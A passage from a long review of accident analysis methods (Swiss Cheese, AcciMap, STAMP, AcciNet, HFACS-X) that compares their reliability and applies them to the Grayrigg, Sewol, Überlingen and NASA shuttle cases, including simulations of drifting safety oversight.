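The published STAMP analysis also omitted images from a measurement train on 21 February, two days before the derailment, which showed that the joints of the second bar were missing. This was relevant feedback, and a control-based analyst would want to know who was supposed to look at the images and how soon. None of the three outputs mentions the 2002 derailment at Potters Bar, which killed seven people. According to RAIB's summary of the investigation, *Report 20/2008* (2008), the Potters Bar inquiry had recommended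 basing points maintenance on risk analysis. Network Rail accepted the idea but did not make it a priority for existing points of the type used at Grayrigg. Even when a method calls for feedback and history, analysts still have to choose which passages to use.

Whether a more thorough analysis is worth the effort depends on who is doing it. Investigators work under commercial and legal pressure, and a safety lesson that arrives too late may be useless. Researchers have more time for a longer analysis. Underwood and Waterson therefore suggested the ATSB model for practitioners and STAMP for researchers. They thought AcciMap could serve both, and that analysts could add the companion charts when they needed more detail.

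A small trial supports part of this advice. Underwood asked six trainee investigators to apply STAMP to a simulated rail accident in a two-hour workshop. On a scale from 0 to 6, they gave it an average of 5.0 for analysing organisational issues, 5.0 for representing relationships between components, and 2.3 for being easy to understand. One trainee complained, "You have to understand STAMP to understand this picture." Despite the high score for organisational issues, the trainees mostly analysed frontline staff in the time they had. Only one listed anyone in company management, and he did not go on to analyse them. All six were using STAMP for the first time, and four felt they had received too little training. They gave it an average of 4.3 for finishing in an acceptable time, so they seem to have had more trouble understanding STAMP than completing the analysis on time.

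### What the evidence did not allow

The top level of the AcciMap is empty because the official report contained no information about national government. Underwood and Waterson had a similar problem with STAMP's eighth step. Network Rail's control structure had changed a great deal since the company took over the tracks in 2002, but they could not establish whether the changes had moved the railway towards higher risk.

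These gaps show only what the report left out. An empty government level does not mean that ministers had no influence on maintenance. Every box in the study came from a passage that RAIB had written. A method could help the researchers sort and connect those passages and notice missing information, but it could not supply that information. During a live investigation, the empty level could have prompted somebody to interview an official or request a budget, but the two researchers were working from a finished report six years after the accident and could only note the gap.

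The ATSB analysis looked more complete, partly because it required less information. Its chart had no level for government, so the lack of information about government left no gap. A chart without gaps is therefore poor evidence that the investigation was complete.

The report describes several changes that look like drift. Network Rail had dropped the independent inspections that took place when contractors maintained the track. A change in access policy in 2005 had restricted the time available for inspections. In April 2006, a revision of the maintenance instructions removed the specific reference to checking the gap that should have been 1.5 mm. But these changes don't show whether the safety margin shrank, and the records needed to measure it were poor. Network Rail did not record when staff tightened the bolts on stretcher bars, so nobody can tell whether they did it less often over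 time. Staff did not have to report loose or missing bolts until April 2006, and many went unreported after that. A rise in reported faults might have reflected only the change in the rule.

RAIB thought the gap had probably been wrong since new switch rails were installed in 2001, and it already measured more than 1.5 mm in 2004. On that evidence, it was a latent condition that persisted for years rather than a gradual loss of safety margin. More interviews might have filled in the AcciMap's top level, but they could not have replaced maintenance records that nobody had kept.

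Underwood and Waterson point out that RAIB may have lacked the resources to investigate further, or may have left out details that were commercially sensitive or would have made the report harder to read. Even if RAIB had used STAMP from the start, these limits might have left some of the same gaps.

### Does Swiss Cheese remain viable?

Underwood and Waterson concluded that the Swiss Cheese Model remains viable, and that AcciMap and STAMP develop earlier accident analysis further rather than breaking with it completely. They argued that the ATSB had added to Reason's ideas without removing any, so if the ATSB model could support an analysis of the whole system, the original model could too. This does not follow, because much of the analysis may have depended on the additions. The chart's levels and arrows come from AcciMap, and the level for the regulator was also added. Underwood and Waterson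 did warn that investigators should apply Swiss Cheese through a proper method. Their study is good evidence that such a method can show organisational causes and the connections between them, but it provides little evidence about the picture of slices on its own.

The study also lacked independent repeat analyses. Underwood explains in a footnote that he first applied all three methods himself and Waterson reviewed the results. The article's reviewers suggested that both researchers do every analysis separately and then compare them, but the two lacked the resources, so Waterson repeated only the AcciMap. His version was "very similar" to Underwood's, but he had already reviewed Underwood's, so the similarity is weak evidence that two analysts starting fresh would agree. Underwood and Waterson also rated the methods themselves, and settling their differences by discussion does not make the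 ratings less subjective.

Applying all three methods to a single finished report was the study's strength, but it also made their results more likely to resemble each other. RAIB had already decided whom to interview, which records to examine and what to publish. If accident models differ mainly in the questions they lead investigators to ask, comparing them after the investigation has ended will miss most of the difference.

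The simulated accident in Underwood's thesis came closer to a suitable test. Before the workshop, four teams of course delegates had examined the site, interviewed witnesses and asked for further evidence to follow their own lines of enquiry. Two teams used the ATSB model and two used STAMP. But the teams had chosen their own methods, and with only two teams for each, any difference in what they asked for could have come from the people rather than the methods. A better experiment would randomly assign methods to many more teams before they saw any evidence, then compare the questions they asked.

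## Reliability tests: do different analysts find the same causes?

Underwood and Waterson rated the reliability of the three methods they applied to the Grayrigg accident but did not measure it. Other researchers have asked several people to analyse the same accident, or compared separate published analyses of the same accident, and counted how often the results matched. Agreement was low enough to matter to anyone who wants to combine models, because a second analysis will usually differ from the first even when it uses the same method.

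### Agreement and accuracy

Inter-rater reliability is the degree to which different analysts using the same method on the same case reach the same findings. Intra-rater reliability is the degree to which one analyst reaches the same findings when repeating the analysis later. Validity concerns whether the findings are right, which researchers usually test by comparing an analysis with an outside standard. High reliability does not guarantee validity, because two analysts who both blame the operator may both be wrong. But if two analysts contradict each other, at least one of them has made a mistake.

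Real accidents have no agreed list of causes against which to score an analyst's findings. The South Korean ferry *Sewol* capsized in April 2014, killing 304 people. Eleven years later, according to *Report Reveals Technical and Human Failures in 2014 Sewol Ferry Disaster* (Schuler, 2025), a maritime tribunal was still issuing findings about the causes, including a faulty steering system and modifications that had made the ship unstable. Not everyone would accept an official report as the standard either. *System theoretic safety analysis of the Sewol-Ho ferry accident in South Korea*, a thesis that applies CAST, judges the official reports inadequate because they missed the most important systemic causes. Researchers often use an expert's analysis as the standard instead, but this measures agreement with the expert, so an analyst who notices something the expert overlooked gets a lower score.

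### Two analysts and one overflow

Suppose Ana and Ben each study the overflowing solvent tank and choose from a list of 20 possible causes. Ana ticks eight and Ben ticks seven, including five that Ana also ticked. Between them they have ticked ten different causes, so their overlap is 5 out of 10, or 50%. If the ten causes that neither ticked also count as agreement, they agree on 15 out of 20, or 75%.

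Signal detection theory, which came out of research on radar and perception, treats Ana's list as a prediction of Ben's. She has five hits (H), two misses (M), which only Ben ticked, three false alarms (F), which only she ticked, and ten correct rejections (C). Her hit rate is H/(H + M), or 5/7, which is 0.71. Her false alarm rate is F/(F + C), or 3/13, which is 0.23. The Matthews correlation coefficient combines all four numbers:

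(H × C − F × M) / √((H + F)(H + M)(C + F)(C + M))

Ana and Ben's score is (50 − 6)/√(8 × 7 × 13 × 12), or 0.47. A score of 1 means the two lists are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

If the list had 20 more causes that were far-fetched, such as a meteorite strike, and neither of them ticked any, their overlap and Ana's hit rate would stay the same, but simple agreement would rise to 88% and the correlation to 0.59. Those two figures would rise because the list contained more causes that nobody would choose, not because Ana and Ben had become more reliable.

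Kappa, another common measure, adjusts simple agreement for the agreement expected by chance, and the two can give very different results. *Reliability and Validity of Six Selected Observational Methods for Risk Assessment* tested ways of judging the strain of repetitive hand work. The method with the highest simple agreement (83%) had the lowest kappa (0.18). This can happen when raters give nearly every case the same rating, because chance alone would then produce high agreement.

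Without a list, somebody also has to decide what counts as a match. If Ana writes "poor alarm management" while Ben writes "technician silenced alarm" and "nobody told the operator", a third person could count one match, two or none.

### The 2023 experiment

*Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* (*Ergonomics*, 2023) compared AcciMap, CAST (under the name STAMP-CAST) and a newer method, AcciNet. Salmon, Hulme and colleagues introduced AcciNet in *The Accident Network (AcciNet)* (2020) to show how normal performance, as well as failure, contributes to accidents. The analyst starts with a network of the tasks a system must carry out, attaches contributory factors to those tasks, and can then classify the factors. In the version of the tank example where nothing broke, the network would connect pumping solvent with answering the alarm, and the new pump would count as a contributory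 factor even though it worked as intended.

Thirty people who worked in safety or human factors completed the experiment in Queensland, Australia, in late 2020. The abstract calls them experts, but before the training only eight claimed medium or high expertise in AcciMap, two in STAMP-CAST and none in AcciNet. After an introduction to systems thinking, they took the methods one at a time. For each method, they had some instruction, practised for 30 minutes in small groups on the *Herald of Free Enterprise* ferry disaster, and then worked alone for an hour on the 2018 collision in which an automated Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Four weeks later they came back and did it all again.

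The researchers gave participants the causes. For AcciMap, participants placed each of 37 factors on one of eight levels and drew links between the factors. For STAMP-CAST, they received 17 factors and a finished control structure, matched each factor to one of 14 control or feedback mechanisms, and then classified the type of failure. For AcciNet, they assigned 35 factors to 19 tasks and classified the factors.

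The researchers measured intra-rater reliability by comparing each person's two attempts. They measured inter-rater reliability by comparing the second attempts of ten of the more experienced participants. The intra-rater scores are means, and the inter-rater scores are medians.

| | AcciMap | STAMP-CAST | AcciNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same analyst, hit rate | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Same analyst, correlation | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
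| Different analysts, hit rate | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| Different analysts, correlation | 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.34 |
| Different analysts, hit rate for placing factors | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| Different analysts, hit rate for linking or classifying | 0.27 | 0.56 | 0.44 |

Different analysts agreed significantly more when they used STAMP-CAST than when they used the other methods. The methods did not differ in how well analysts reproduced their own work. No method reached a hit rate of 0.8, the level the researchers had set as acceptable.

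### Why STAMP-CAST scored higher

Most of STAMP-CAST's lead over AcciMap comes from the second step. When placing factors, analysts agreed almost as often with AcciMap (0.57) as with STAMP-CAST (0.61). In the second step, AcciMap analysts draw links between factors, so with 37 factors they have to decide which of 666 possible pairs matter. STAMP-CAST analysts pick a type of failure from a short list, which is much easier to repeat. The low score for links is still a weakness of AcciMap, since its readers rely on the arrows, but it is less useful for judging whether control-based thinking leads people to the same causes.

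STAMP-CAST's lead in agreement may partly reflect a real strength of the method. Its users sorted factors into 14 categories, compared with eight for AcciMap's users, so they were less likely to agree by chance. AcciNet's users also had fixed categories but agreed less than STAMP-CAST's users, which suggests that fixed categories alone are not enough to produce the higher agreement.

Giving participants a finished control structure probably raised agreement a good deal. The study acknowledges that agreement would have been lower if they had drawn their own. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) notes that control structures in STPA vary with the analyst's perspective and strongly affect the result. So the experiment left out a step where STAMP users are especially likely to disagree.

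The statistical test also makes the difference look more certain than it is. The study made 90 comparisons for each method, but ten people form only 45 pairs, and each pair was counted twice, once in each direction. Each person also belongs to nine pairs, so one unusual analyst could change many of the scores, and another ten people might produce a noticeably different gap.

Higher agreement did not come with higher accuracy, either. Hulme, Stanton and colleagues (2021), in *Are accident analysis methods fit for purpose?*, used the same procedure to compare participants' work with an expert analysis. The three methods were about equally accurate, and the researchers considered none of them accurate enough. The 2023 study recommends that practitioners consider STAMP-CAST, particularly if they work alone or in small teams. That advice is reasonable for someone who already has the causes and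 a control structure, but an investigator starting with a wreck and some witnesses still has to work those out.

### Do fixed categories inflate agreement?

Research in health care suggests that people agree more easily on how to label causes than on how many there are. *The nature and causes of unintended events reported at ten emergency departments* cites an earlier reliability test of its method, in which kappa was 0.45 for the number of root causes, 0.70 for sorting causes into main categories and 0.63 for subcategories. Agreement is also higher when categories are broader. In *Development of the major trauma case review tool*, reviewers agreed 86% of the time at the broadest level of classification, 67% at the next and 63% at the finest.

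Tests of HFACS often give analysts causes that have already been identified and ask them only to classify them. In *Assessment of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)*, Ergai, Cohen and colleagues asked 125 safety professionals to classify 95 causal factors from real events, five for each of the system's 19 categories. Such a test can reveal a confusing category, but it cannot show whether the same professionals would have found those factors in an investigation.

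Categories are useful for comparing many accidents, and other researchers have added them to AcciMap for similar reasons. *Developing a contributing factor classification scheme for Rasmussen's AcciMap* (2017) offers organisers of outdoor activities 14 broad codes, divided into 107 specific factors. However, a shared label can hide a disagreement. Two analysts of the Black Hawk shootdown could both record "inadequate feedback to the joint commander", one because audits were missing and the other because no one represented the helicopters at the weekly meeting. A reliability test would count this as agreement, although the analysts would recommend different repairs.

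### When analysts find their own causes

A workshop for Scottish health service staff came closer to real analysis. Igene, Johnson and Long (2021), in *An evaluation of the formalised AcciMap approach for accident analysis in healthcare*, divided 15 people into three teams, gave them an hour's training and allowed two hours for the exercise. All the participants had investigated incidents before, but none had used AcciMap. They received a timeline of events, with no analysis, for a case in which a patient underwent a heart procedure meant for someone else.

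The teams drew 15, 31 and 21 causal links. Even if the team with 31 had included all 15 of the smallest team's links, those two maps would have overlapped by only 48%. *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* reports that the teams were more consistent about front-line events than about organisational causes. That is discouraging, because organisational causes are a large part of what the newer methods are supposed to add. The material may partly explain the difference, since a timeline records events such as who telephoned whom at 6:15 in the morning, but the teams had to infer much of what lay behind them.

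*Four studies, two methods, one accident* (Filho, Jun and Waterson, 2018) compared four separate analyses of the *Sewol* disaster. The two that used STAMP shared 65% of their causal factors, and the two that used AcciMap shared 38%. The overlap between the methods was only 8%. The STAMP analyses produced recommendations for more levels of the system than the AcciMap analyses did.

Each within-method figure comes from a single pair of studies, so it could easily reflect how alike the two sets of authors were. The counting also involves judgement. An earlier conference paper, *Four studies, two methods and one accident* (Filho, Jun and Waterson, 2017), gave 61% and 31% for what appears to be the same comparison. It also found that the recommendations reflected each analyst's focus and knowledge.

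The 8% overlap between methods is harder to interpret. Filho and colleagues treat overlap as a measure of validity, which makes 8% a very poor result. It could also support combining models, since a second method that found exactly the same causes would add nothing. But different people applied each method, and they may have described the same problem in different words. At Grayrigg, where two researchers worked together from one report, the ATSB chart and the AcciMap contained nearly the same boxes. Much of the difference over the *Sewol* may therefore come from the analysts rather than the methods.

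### What a second model adds

Because the tank overflow is invented, we can decide which causes were real. Suppose six of the 20 listed causes contributed. Ana and Ben each found five of the six, and four of these were on both lists. Pooling their lists captures all six but also includes four false causes. Keeping only the causes they both ticked loses two real ones and still includes one false one. In a real investigation, nobody could check which causes were real, and *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* warns that pooling unreliable analyses adds false alarms as well as correct findings.

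Ana and Ben would get the same result whether they used one model or two. A second model corrects the first only when it leads to evidence that can settle the matter. For example, an analyst using STAMP on the Black Hawk shootdown would ask about the radios, and a technician could test them, so the answer would not depend on the analyst's judgement. Reclassifying the silenced alarm from "latent condition" to "inadequate feedback" gives the investigator nothing new to test, although it may suggest a different repair.

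New findings from a second model are weak evidence for combining models unless we know what repeating the first would have produced. In the 2023 experiment, people who used the same method on the same material again four weeks later matched only about 55% of their earlier choices. If an analyst uses AcciMap and then STAMP, and half of the second analysis is new, a second AcciMap analysis might have differed just as much. Kim (2015), in *Assessment of accident theories for major accidents*, applied four theories to the *Sewol* sinking, including Turner's and Rasmussen's, and obtained 23 different causes. The list is useful, but applying one theory four times might also have produced a long one.

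Differences in the time spent on each method cause a similar problem. *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016) describes an experiment in which 21 students at the University of Stuttgart looked for software safety requirements with STPA and two older methods, fault tree analysis and failure mode and effects analysis (which works through the ways each component could fail). STPA was the most effective but took the longest. The students might have found more with the older methods if they had spent longer on them.

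### An experiment to separate the effects

A better test would assign analysts at random to five groups. The hours in this proposed design are only illustrative.

| Group | Analysts | Models | Hours per analyst | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Long | 1 | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| Two models | 1 | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| Pair, same model | 2 | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| Pair, different models | 2 | 1 each | 4 | 8 |

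Comparing "long" with "two models" would isolate the effect of a second model, because both groups have one analyst and eight hours. Comparing the two kinds of pair would show whether a second model still helps when there are two analysts. Comparing "short" with "long" would show the effect of time, and comparing "long" with "pair, same model" would show the effect of a second analyst. Half of the single-model analysts should use STAMP and half AcciMap. If they all used AcciMap and STAMP were the better method, the gain from adding STAMP would look like a benefit of combining the two.

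The analysts should investigate a simulated accident, asking for evidence as they go, and judges who don't know which group produced each result should score them. The simulation's designers would know which causes they had planted. But a designer who thinks in terms of barriers will tend to plant failed barriers, so people who favour different accident models should design several accidents between them. The experiment would also need many more analysts than the ten used for the 2023 inter-rater scores.

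Nobody appears to have run this experiment, or to have published another reliability test comparing AcciMap, STAMP-CAST and AcciNet since 2023. The 2023 study proposes one part of the experiment, comparing teams with individuals, and suggests that teams might give more stable results. The comparison between "long" and "two models" would be the easiest to run first, since it needs only individual analysts and one extra day of their time.

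## Überlingen and Columbia: two attempts to join the models

Some researchers have combined the models without waiting for an experiment on whether this helps, using ideas from one to fill a gap in another. Harris and Li (2010), in *An Extension of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System* (HFACS), combined Swiss Cheese with a control-based model. They used STAMP to explain how one HFACS category leads to another, and tried the result on the mid-air collision over Überlingen, Germany. Nancy Leveson's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) combined drift with a control-based model by simulating how safety oversight at NASA might weaken over decades.

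### The collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154M of the Russian carrier Bashkirian Airlines and a DHL Boeing 757 freighter were converging at about 36,000 feet near Überlingen. Skyguide, a Swiss company, controlled the airspace from Zurich. Less than a minute before the collision, its controller noticed the conflict and told the Tupolev to descend. Both aircraft carried TCAS, an automatic system that detects nearby traffic and, in an emergency, tells one crew to climb and the other to descend. It told the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's pilots followed TCAS and the Tupolev's followed the controller, so both aircraft descended. They collided at 34,890 feet, killing all 69 people on the Tupolev and both pilots of the Boeing.

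The controller was working two positions alone. His colleague was resting in another room, which broke the regulations but was common on quiet nights. Technicians were upgrading the centre's systems, so the visual conflict alert, which normally gave 120 seconds' warning, was off. An audible alert sounded 32 seconds before the collision, but nobody heard it. The main telephone lines were down for the same work and the backup line was faulty, so controllers in neighbouring Karlsruhe could not warn him by phone. The controller was also struggling to hand over a delayed Airbus by telephone, and he missed several radio calls while dealing with it on another frequency.

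International procedures gave TCAS instructions priority over a controller's, but Germany's accident investigators found the rules for TCAS incomplete and partly contradictory. They also blamed Skyguide's management, which had for years tolerated having only one controller working at night.

### Sorting causes with HFACS

Scott Shappell and Douglas Wiegmann developed HFACS for US naval aviation. They grouped its categories into four levels and assumed that each level affects the one below. The table shows where Harris and Li placed the main findings.

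| Level and categories | Zurich control centre | Bashkirian Airlines |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe acts: skill-based, decision and perceptual errors; routine and exceptional violations | The controller noticed the conflict late | The captain kept descending after TCAS ordered a climb |
| Preconditions: mental state, physiological state, physical or mental limitations, teamwork, personal readiness, physical environment, technology | Overload; missing alert and telephone lines | Confusion about the Boeing's position; poor teamwork; no practice with TCAS |
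| Unsafe supervision: inadequate supervision, inappropriate plans, uncorrected problems, supervisory violations | Ordinary night staffing during the upgrade | Lectures on TCAS but no simulator training |
| Organisational influences: resources, climate, processes | Tolerance of a lone controller; a poorly coordinated upgrade | No simulator equipped with TCAS |

HFACS doesn't show how one entry led to the next, though someone who reads down a column will probably see a story in it. Dekker has criticised it for confusing sorting with analysis, and for moving errors to higher levels of the organisation instead of finding solutions. Several studies have since found statistical associations between categories on different levels. Harris and Li, who carried out some of them, call these associations "paths of influence" and accept that they don't reveal the mechanism.

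HFACS also treats all outside influences as entering an organisation at the top. That may suit a navy, which trains its own pilots and runs its own airfields and traffic control, but an airline's crew takes instructions from controllers employed by other organisations. The controller in Zurich affected the Tupolev's crew directly, not through their airline's management.

### Adding control flaws

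Harris and Li called their extended version HFACS-X. It has three steps:

1. Carry out a separate HFACS analysis for each organisation that contributed to the accident.
2. Connect the organisations. An error leaves one organisation through the unsafe act of someone at the front line, and it can enter another at any level.
3. Label each link, inside or between organisations, with one of STAMP's control flaws. Their list has 12, in three groups: inadequate control actions, inadequate execution of control actions, and inadequate or missing feedback.

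The next table lists five of the links. The last column gives an interpretation of the questions each label could lead an investigator to ask.

| Cause | Effect | Control flaw | Question for the investigator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skyguide's managers tolerated a lone controller | Supervisors did not enforce the staffing rule | Inadequate control action | Who could have stopped the practice? |
| Skyguide coordinated the upgrade poorly | Staffing stayed the same during the work | Inadequate control action | Who had to approve staffing before equipment went off? |
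| The visual alert and telephone lines were off | The controller missed that the aircraft were still converging | Missing feedback | How could he have checked the effect of his order? |
| The controller gave the wrong position for the Boeing | The Tupolev's crew became more confused | Inadequate execution: communication flaw | How could the crew have checked the position? |
| Bashkirian taught TCAS without a simulator | The crew had no practical experience of its orders | Inadequate execution: communication flaw | Had anyone tested whether crews would obey TCAS over a controller? |

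The links are most useful where they cross between organisations. HFACS alone classifies the crew's confusion as an "adverse mental state" at Bashkirian, so an investigator would look to the airline's supervisors for the reason. The link to Zurich shows that Skyguide is responsible for part of the fix. The labels also separate controls that didn't exist from controls that people didn't use. A stand-by controller and a system manager were on call that night, but nobody called them, and hiring more staff would not have fixed that.

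HFACS-X needs little data, since Harris and Li worked only from the published investigation and two sets of categories. But some of the links are much weaker than others, and they all look the same in the diagrams. For example, one link runs from Bashkirian's top management to the missing simulator. Harris and Li thought it "somewhat harsh" to criticise the airline for this, because it flew so rarely outside Russia, but they included the link "for completeness".

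Another link does not fit the facts they give. They write that Russian rules required the left-hand of two converging aircraft to descend, and that the Tupolev was on the left. But they also put the Boeing at the Tupolev's 10 o'clock, ahead and to the left, so the Tupolev was on the right and should have climbed under the rule as they describe it. The controller wrongly reported the Boeing at 2 o'clock, which could have made a descent look correct, but the crew had already started descending by then. The conflict between Russian and international rules may still have mattered through training or habit, but this argument doesn't establish that.

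The same link breaks the method's own rule about how errors travel, because no front-line operator passed the conflicting rules on to Bashkirian. The rules came from the International Civil Aviation Organization and the Russian authorities. Neither gets its own HFACS analysis, although the German investigators listed the rules for TCAS among the systemic causes.

Nobody has checked the links against an outside standard. Harris and Li cite evidence that analysts can use the HFACS categories reliably, but say that the reliability of the added control flaws still "needs to be established". They tried the method on one accident, did the coding themselves and did not compare its recommendations with those from HFACS or STAMP alone. In the 2023 reliability experiment, participants often disagreed about STAMP's types of failure even when they were given the causes. HFACS-X analysts also have to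 decide which causes to connect.

### Normalization of deviance

HFACS-X can show that Skyguide's managers tolerated a lone controller, but not how a breach of the rules became ordinary. The best-known explanation of that kind comes from the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Two rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in a booster rocket, and hot gas burned through it. Gas had damaged O-rings on earlier flights, although the design allowed for no damage. On the evening before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters warned that cold weather would make the seals less reliable, but their managers overruled them.

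In her 1996 book on the Challenger launch decision, the American sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that engineers and managers had gradually come to regard O-ring damage as normal, a process she called the normalization of deviance. Many people had concluded instead that managers knowingly broke safety rules to stay on schedule. When damage first appeared, engineers investigated it, found what looked like an adequate margin and formally accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew again safely. When more damage appeared, they compared it with the damage they had already accepted rather than with the original expectation of no damage. They followed NASA's review procedures throughout, which made each acceptance more convincing to the next group of reviewers.

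At Alaska Airlines, the maintenance schedule itself changed. In Vaughan's account, the written rules could stay the same while people changed what they counted as a warning. An auditor who compared practice with procedure might therefore have found little wrong.

On 1 February 2003 the shuttle *Columbia* broke up over Texas during its return to Earth, killing another seven astronauts. During launch, a briefcase-sized piece of insulating foam had hit the left wing and damaged its heat protection. Foam had also come off on earlier flights. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board devoted a chapter of its 2003 report to the history behind the accident and asked why NASA had kept flying with a known problem, much as the *Challenger* investigators had asked about the O-rings. The Lawrence Journal-World's *Investigators find ‘echoes’ of previous shuttle disaster* reported the board's conclusion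 that managers before both accidents had become used to a lingering fault and allowed unsafe flights. The Center for Public Integrity quotes the board's judgement that management practices "were as much a cause of the accident as the foam".

The board also found that reforms had worn away. The *Challenger* investigators had criticised a "silent safety" programme that lacked money, staff, independence and authority. NASA told the new board that any employee could now halt an operation at the first sign of trouble, but the board found only the remains of a once strong safety programme. Leveson and Cutcher-Gershenfeld, in *What System Safety Engineering Can Learn from the Columbia Accident*, write that the programme had kept its name but most of its important functions had disappeared or passed to contractors.

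The parallel is weaker support for Vaughan's theory than it might seem, because she worked with the board and urged it to give organisational causes equal weight. Her theory also leaves open how long the improvement would last if NASA strengthened its oversight again, and what would show that it was fading.

### Turning drift into a simulation

Leveson's group tried to answer this with system dynamics, a simulation method that Jay Forrester created at MIT in the 1950s. A system dynamics model consists of stocks, which are quantities that build up or drain away, and rules for how fast they change. In the group's teaching example, one person in a population of 100 starts out knowing some news. If K people know it, the number who learn it each month is K × (100 − K)/100. That is about one person a month at the start, 25 a month when half the people know, and about one a month again near the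 end. The surge in the middle comes from the way people who know the news meet people who don't, without anyone planning it.

Two kinds of feedback drive such models. In a reinforcing loop, a change leads to more change in the same direction. In a balancing loop, a change sets off a response that counteracts it. Delays matter too, because people may keep pushing a system in one direction long after they should have stopped.

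Leveson, Barrett and colleagues (2005), in *Modeling, Analyzing, and Engineering NASA's Safety Culture*, began with three loops:

- **Pushing the Limit** is reinforcing. Pressure to perform raises the launch rate, successful launches raise expectations, and higher expectations bring more pressure.
- **Problems Have Been Fixed** is a balancing loop. Safety work solves problems, people become complacent, and the organisation cuts back on safety work.
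- **Limits to Success**, also balancing, contains the first loop. As the shuttle flies more and safety work shrinks, risk grows until an accident ends the run of success.

Accidents usually come years after the cuts, which appear harmless in the meantime and so encourage more. Even a simple simulation of these loops produced repeated cycles in which risk rose unnoticed, and its results suggested that managers should examine safety most closely when a programme seems to be doing well. Rasmussen's boundary model describes the same pressures, but it has no rates or delays, so it can't show how they would develop over time.

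The full model had nine linked parts, covering the launch rate, the safety budget, staff skills, the ageing of the shuttles and the handling of incidents, among other things. One part represented how successful senior managers thought the programme was. A long run of launches without an accident made them regard the shuttle as safe and "operational", so they gave safety a lower priority. According to *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight*, the board had listed this mistake, treating a still developmental shuttle as operational, among the accident's organisational causes.

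In this first study, the link to STAMP was mostly theoretical. The researchers tried to draw NASA's control structure but decided it was "too much of a mess" to analyse, so they concentrated on the simulation.

A study of the Independent Technical Authority, which NASA introduced after *Columbia*, combined a control structure with the simulation. The Authority gave senior engineers control over technical requirements, with budgets and managers separate from those of the shuttle programme. This time the researchers could base the control structure on the official plan. They assigned each safety requirement to someone in the structure and used STPA to identify how that person's decisions might go wrong. The Authority could approve something unsafe, forbid something safe, take too long, or make a good decision that had no effect. The analysis produced 250 risks, far too many to monitor. About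 three-quarters of them corresponded to variables in the simulation, so the researchers could rank those risks by how strongly the variables responded when conditions changed.

### When oversight decays

In the first study's basic runs, concern for safety briefly overtook concern for performance after an accident. Work on the underlying causes lasted about as long as the shuttles were grounded. Once flights resumed, performance became the bigger concern, and risk, which had dipped only slightly, began rising again.

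*Using System Dynamics for Safety and Risk Management in Complex Engineering Systems* (Dulac, Leveson and colleagues, 2005) reports 200 runs of the simulation for the Authority, each varying the inputs that described the Authority by up to 30% in either direction. In every run, the Authority's effectiveness rose at first in a burst of enthusiasm. In more than three-quarters of them, it stayed high for a long time, then declined slowly before levelling off. Success caused the decline, because as accidents became a distant memory, people saw safety as a solved problem, money went elsewhere and the quality of safety analyses fell.

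In the remaining runs, the Authority collapsed soon after its early rise because it had too little money, staff or support. NASA responded to later accidents by spending more on safety, but the Authority had lost so much credibility that the money did little good. Its staff fell behind and issued large numbers of waivers, which are permissions to fly without meeting a requirement. In these runs, the Authority needed rescuing before the accidents, when the need seemed smallest.

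The model also includes a more specific way for oversight to fail. When incidents increase, investigators at first work faster and keep up. If the number keeps growing, they start to cut corners and their fixes become less effective, which leads to more incidents and turns a balancing loop into a reinforcing one. This is a useful warning for safety offices that staff for an average workload.

The researchers used the runs to look for early warnings. Waivers were a poor one because they accumulated only after risk had begun to climb steeply. The number of incidents under investigation looked better, but in the published graph it rises with risk, not before it. It could also stay low because nobody was reporting problems. Dulac and colleagues thought the Authority's ability to keep recruiting the best engineers was a more promising sign, since staff quickly notice which jobs have lost their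 prestige.

### What the simulation assumed

In the first study, introducing an independent authority lowered the level of risk. This was almost certain to happen, because the researchers had assumed that the authority would bring in highly regarded people, give them more power, remove the fear of reporting problems and judge repairs without bias. The more informative result is that risk still rose over time, because the shuttles kept ageing and people still became complacent.

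Another run compared fixing the symptoms of an accident, such as the foam, with fixing its underlying causes. Fixing only the causes worked better than fixing only the symptoms or doing some of both, because the model had a fixed budget and money spent on symptoms left less for causes. A real agency that had just lost a shuttle might receive extra funds, and it could hardly fly again without fixing the foam.

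More surprisingly, giving contractors more of the work made little difference to risk in the model until NASA no longer had enough skilled staff to oversee them, after which risk rose sharply. Such a threshold is plausible, but using the model to find NASA's own threshold would require good data on its staff.

The figure of "more than three-quarters" depends on the researchers' choice to vary the inputs by 30%, so it is not the Authority's chance of success. The runs also covered 1,000 months, or about 83 years, while the real shuttles flew for 30 years. The 2005 paper connects a serious incident or accident around month 850 of a successful run with ageing equipment, but that event was an input. According to Dulac, Owens and colleagues (2007), in *Demonstration of a New Dynamic Approach to Risk Analysis*, the researchers had themselves injected an incident near the end of the runs.

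Experts on NASA and on safety culture reviewed the model's parts, and the researchers ran each part separately to see whether it behaved sensibly. For example, the safety budget should have stayed constant when there was no outside pressure. These tests can catch mistakes in the logic, but neither of the 2005 publications compares the simulated curves with NASA's actual numbers of waivers, investigations or safety staff. The researchers also built the model partly from the reports on *Challenger* and *Columbia*, so reproducing the decay described in those reports is not independent evidence for the model. It shows that the suggested causes are enough to produce the pattern, but other causes might produce it too.

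A fairer test would have used data up to a certain year to predict the next few years. That would have been difficult, because NASA was reorganising so quickly that the model of the Authority, based on a March 2005 plan, soon needed updating.

The work was also laborious. For a later model of NASA's programme to develop new spacecraft, the team interviewed 44 people over three months and produced more than 220 pages of partial transcripts. In the model, very aggressive enforcement of the schedule shortened development by less than 2% but greatly reduced safety, a result managers could use. However, the team lacked the time and money to complete the control structure, so they took their list of risks from interviews instead of STPA. Of these three studies, only the one on the Authority used both halves of the hybrid in full.

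### Do the models disagree about cause?

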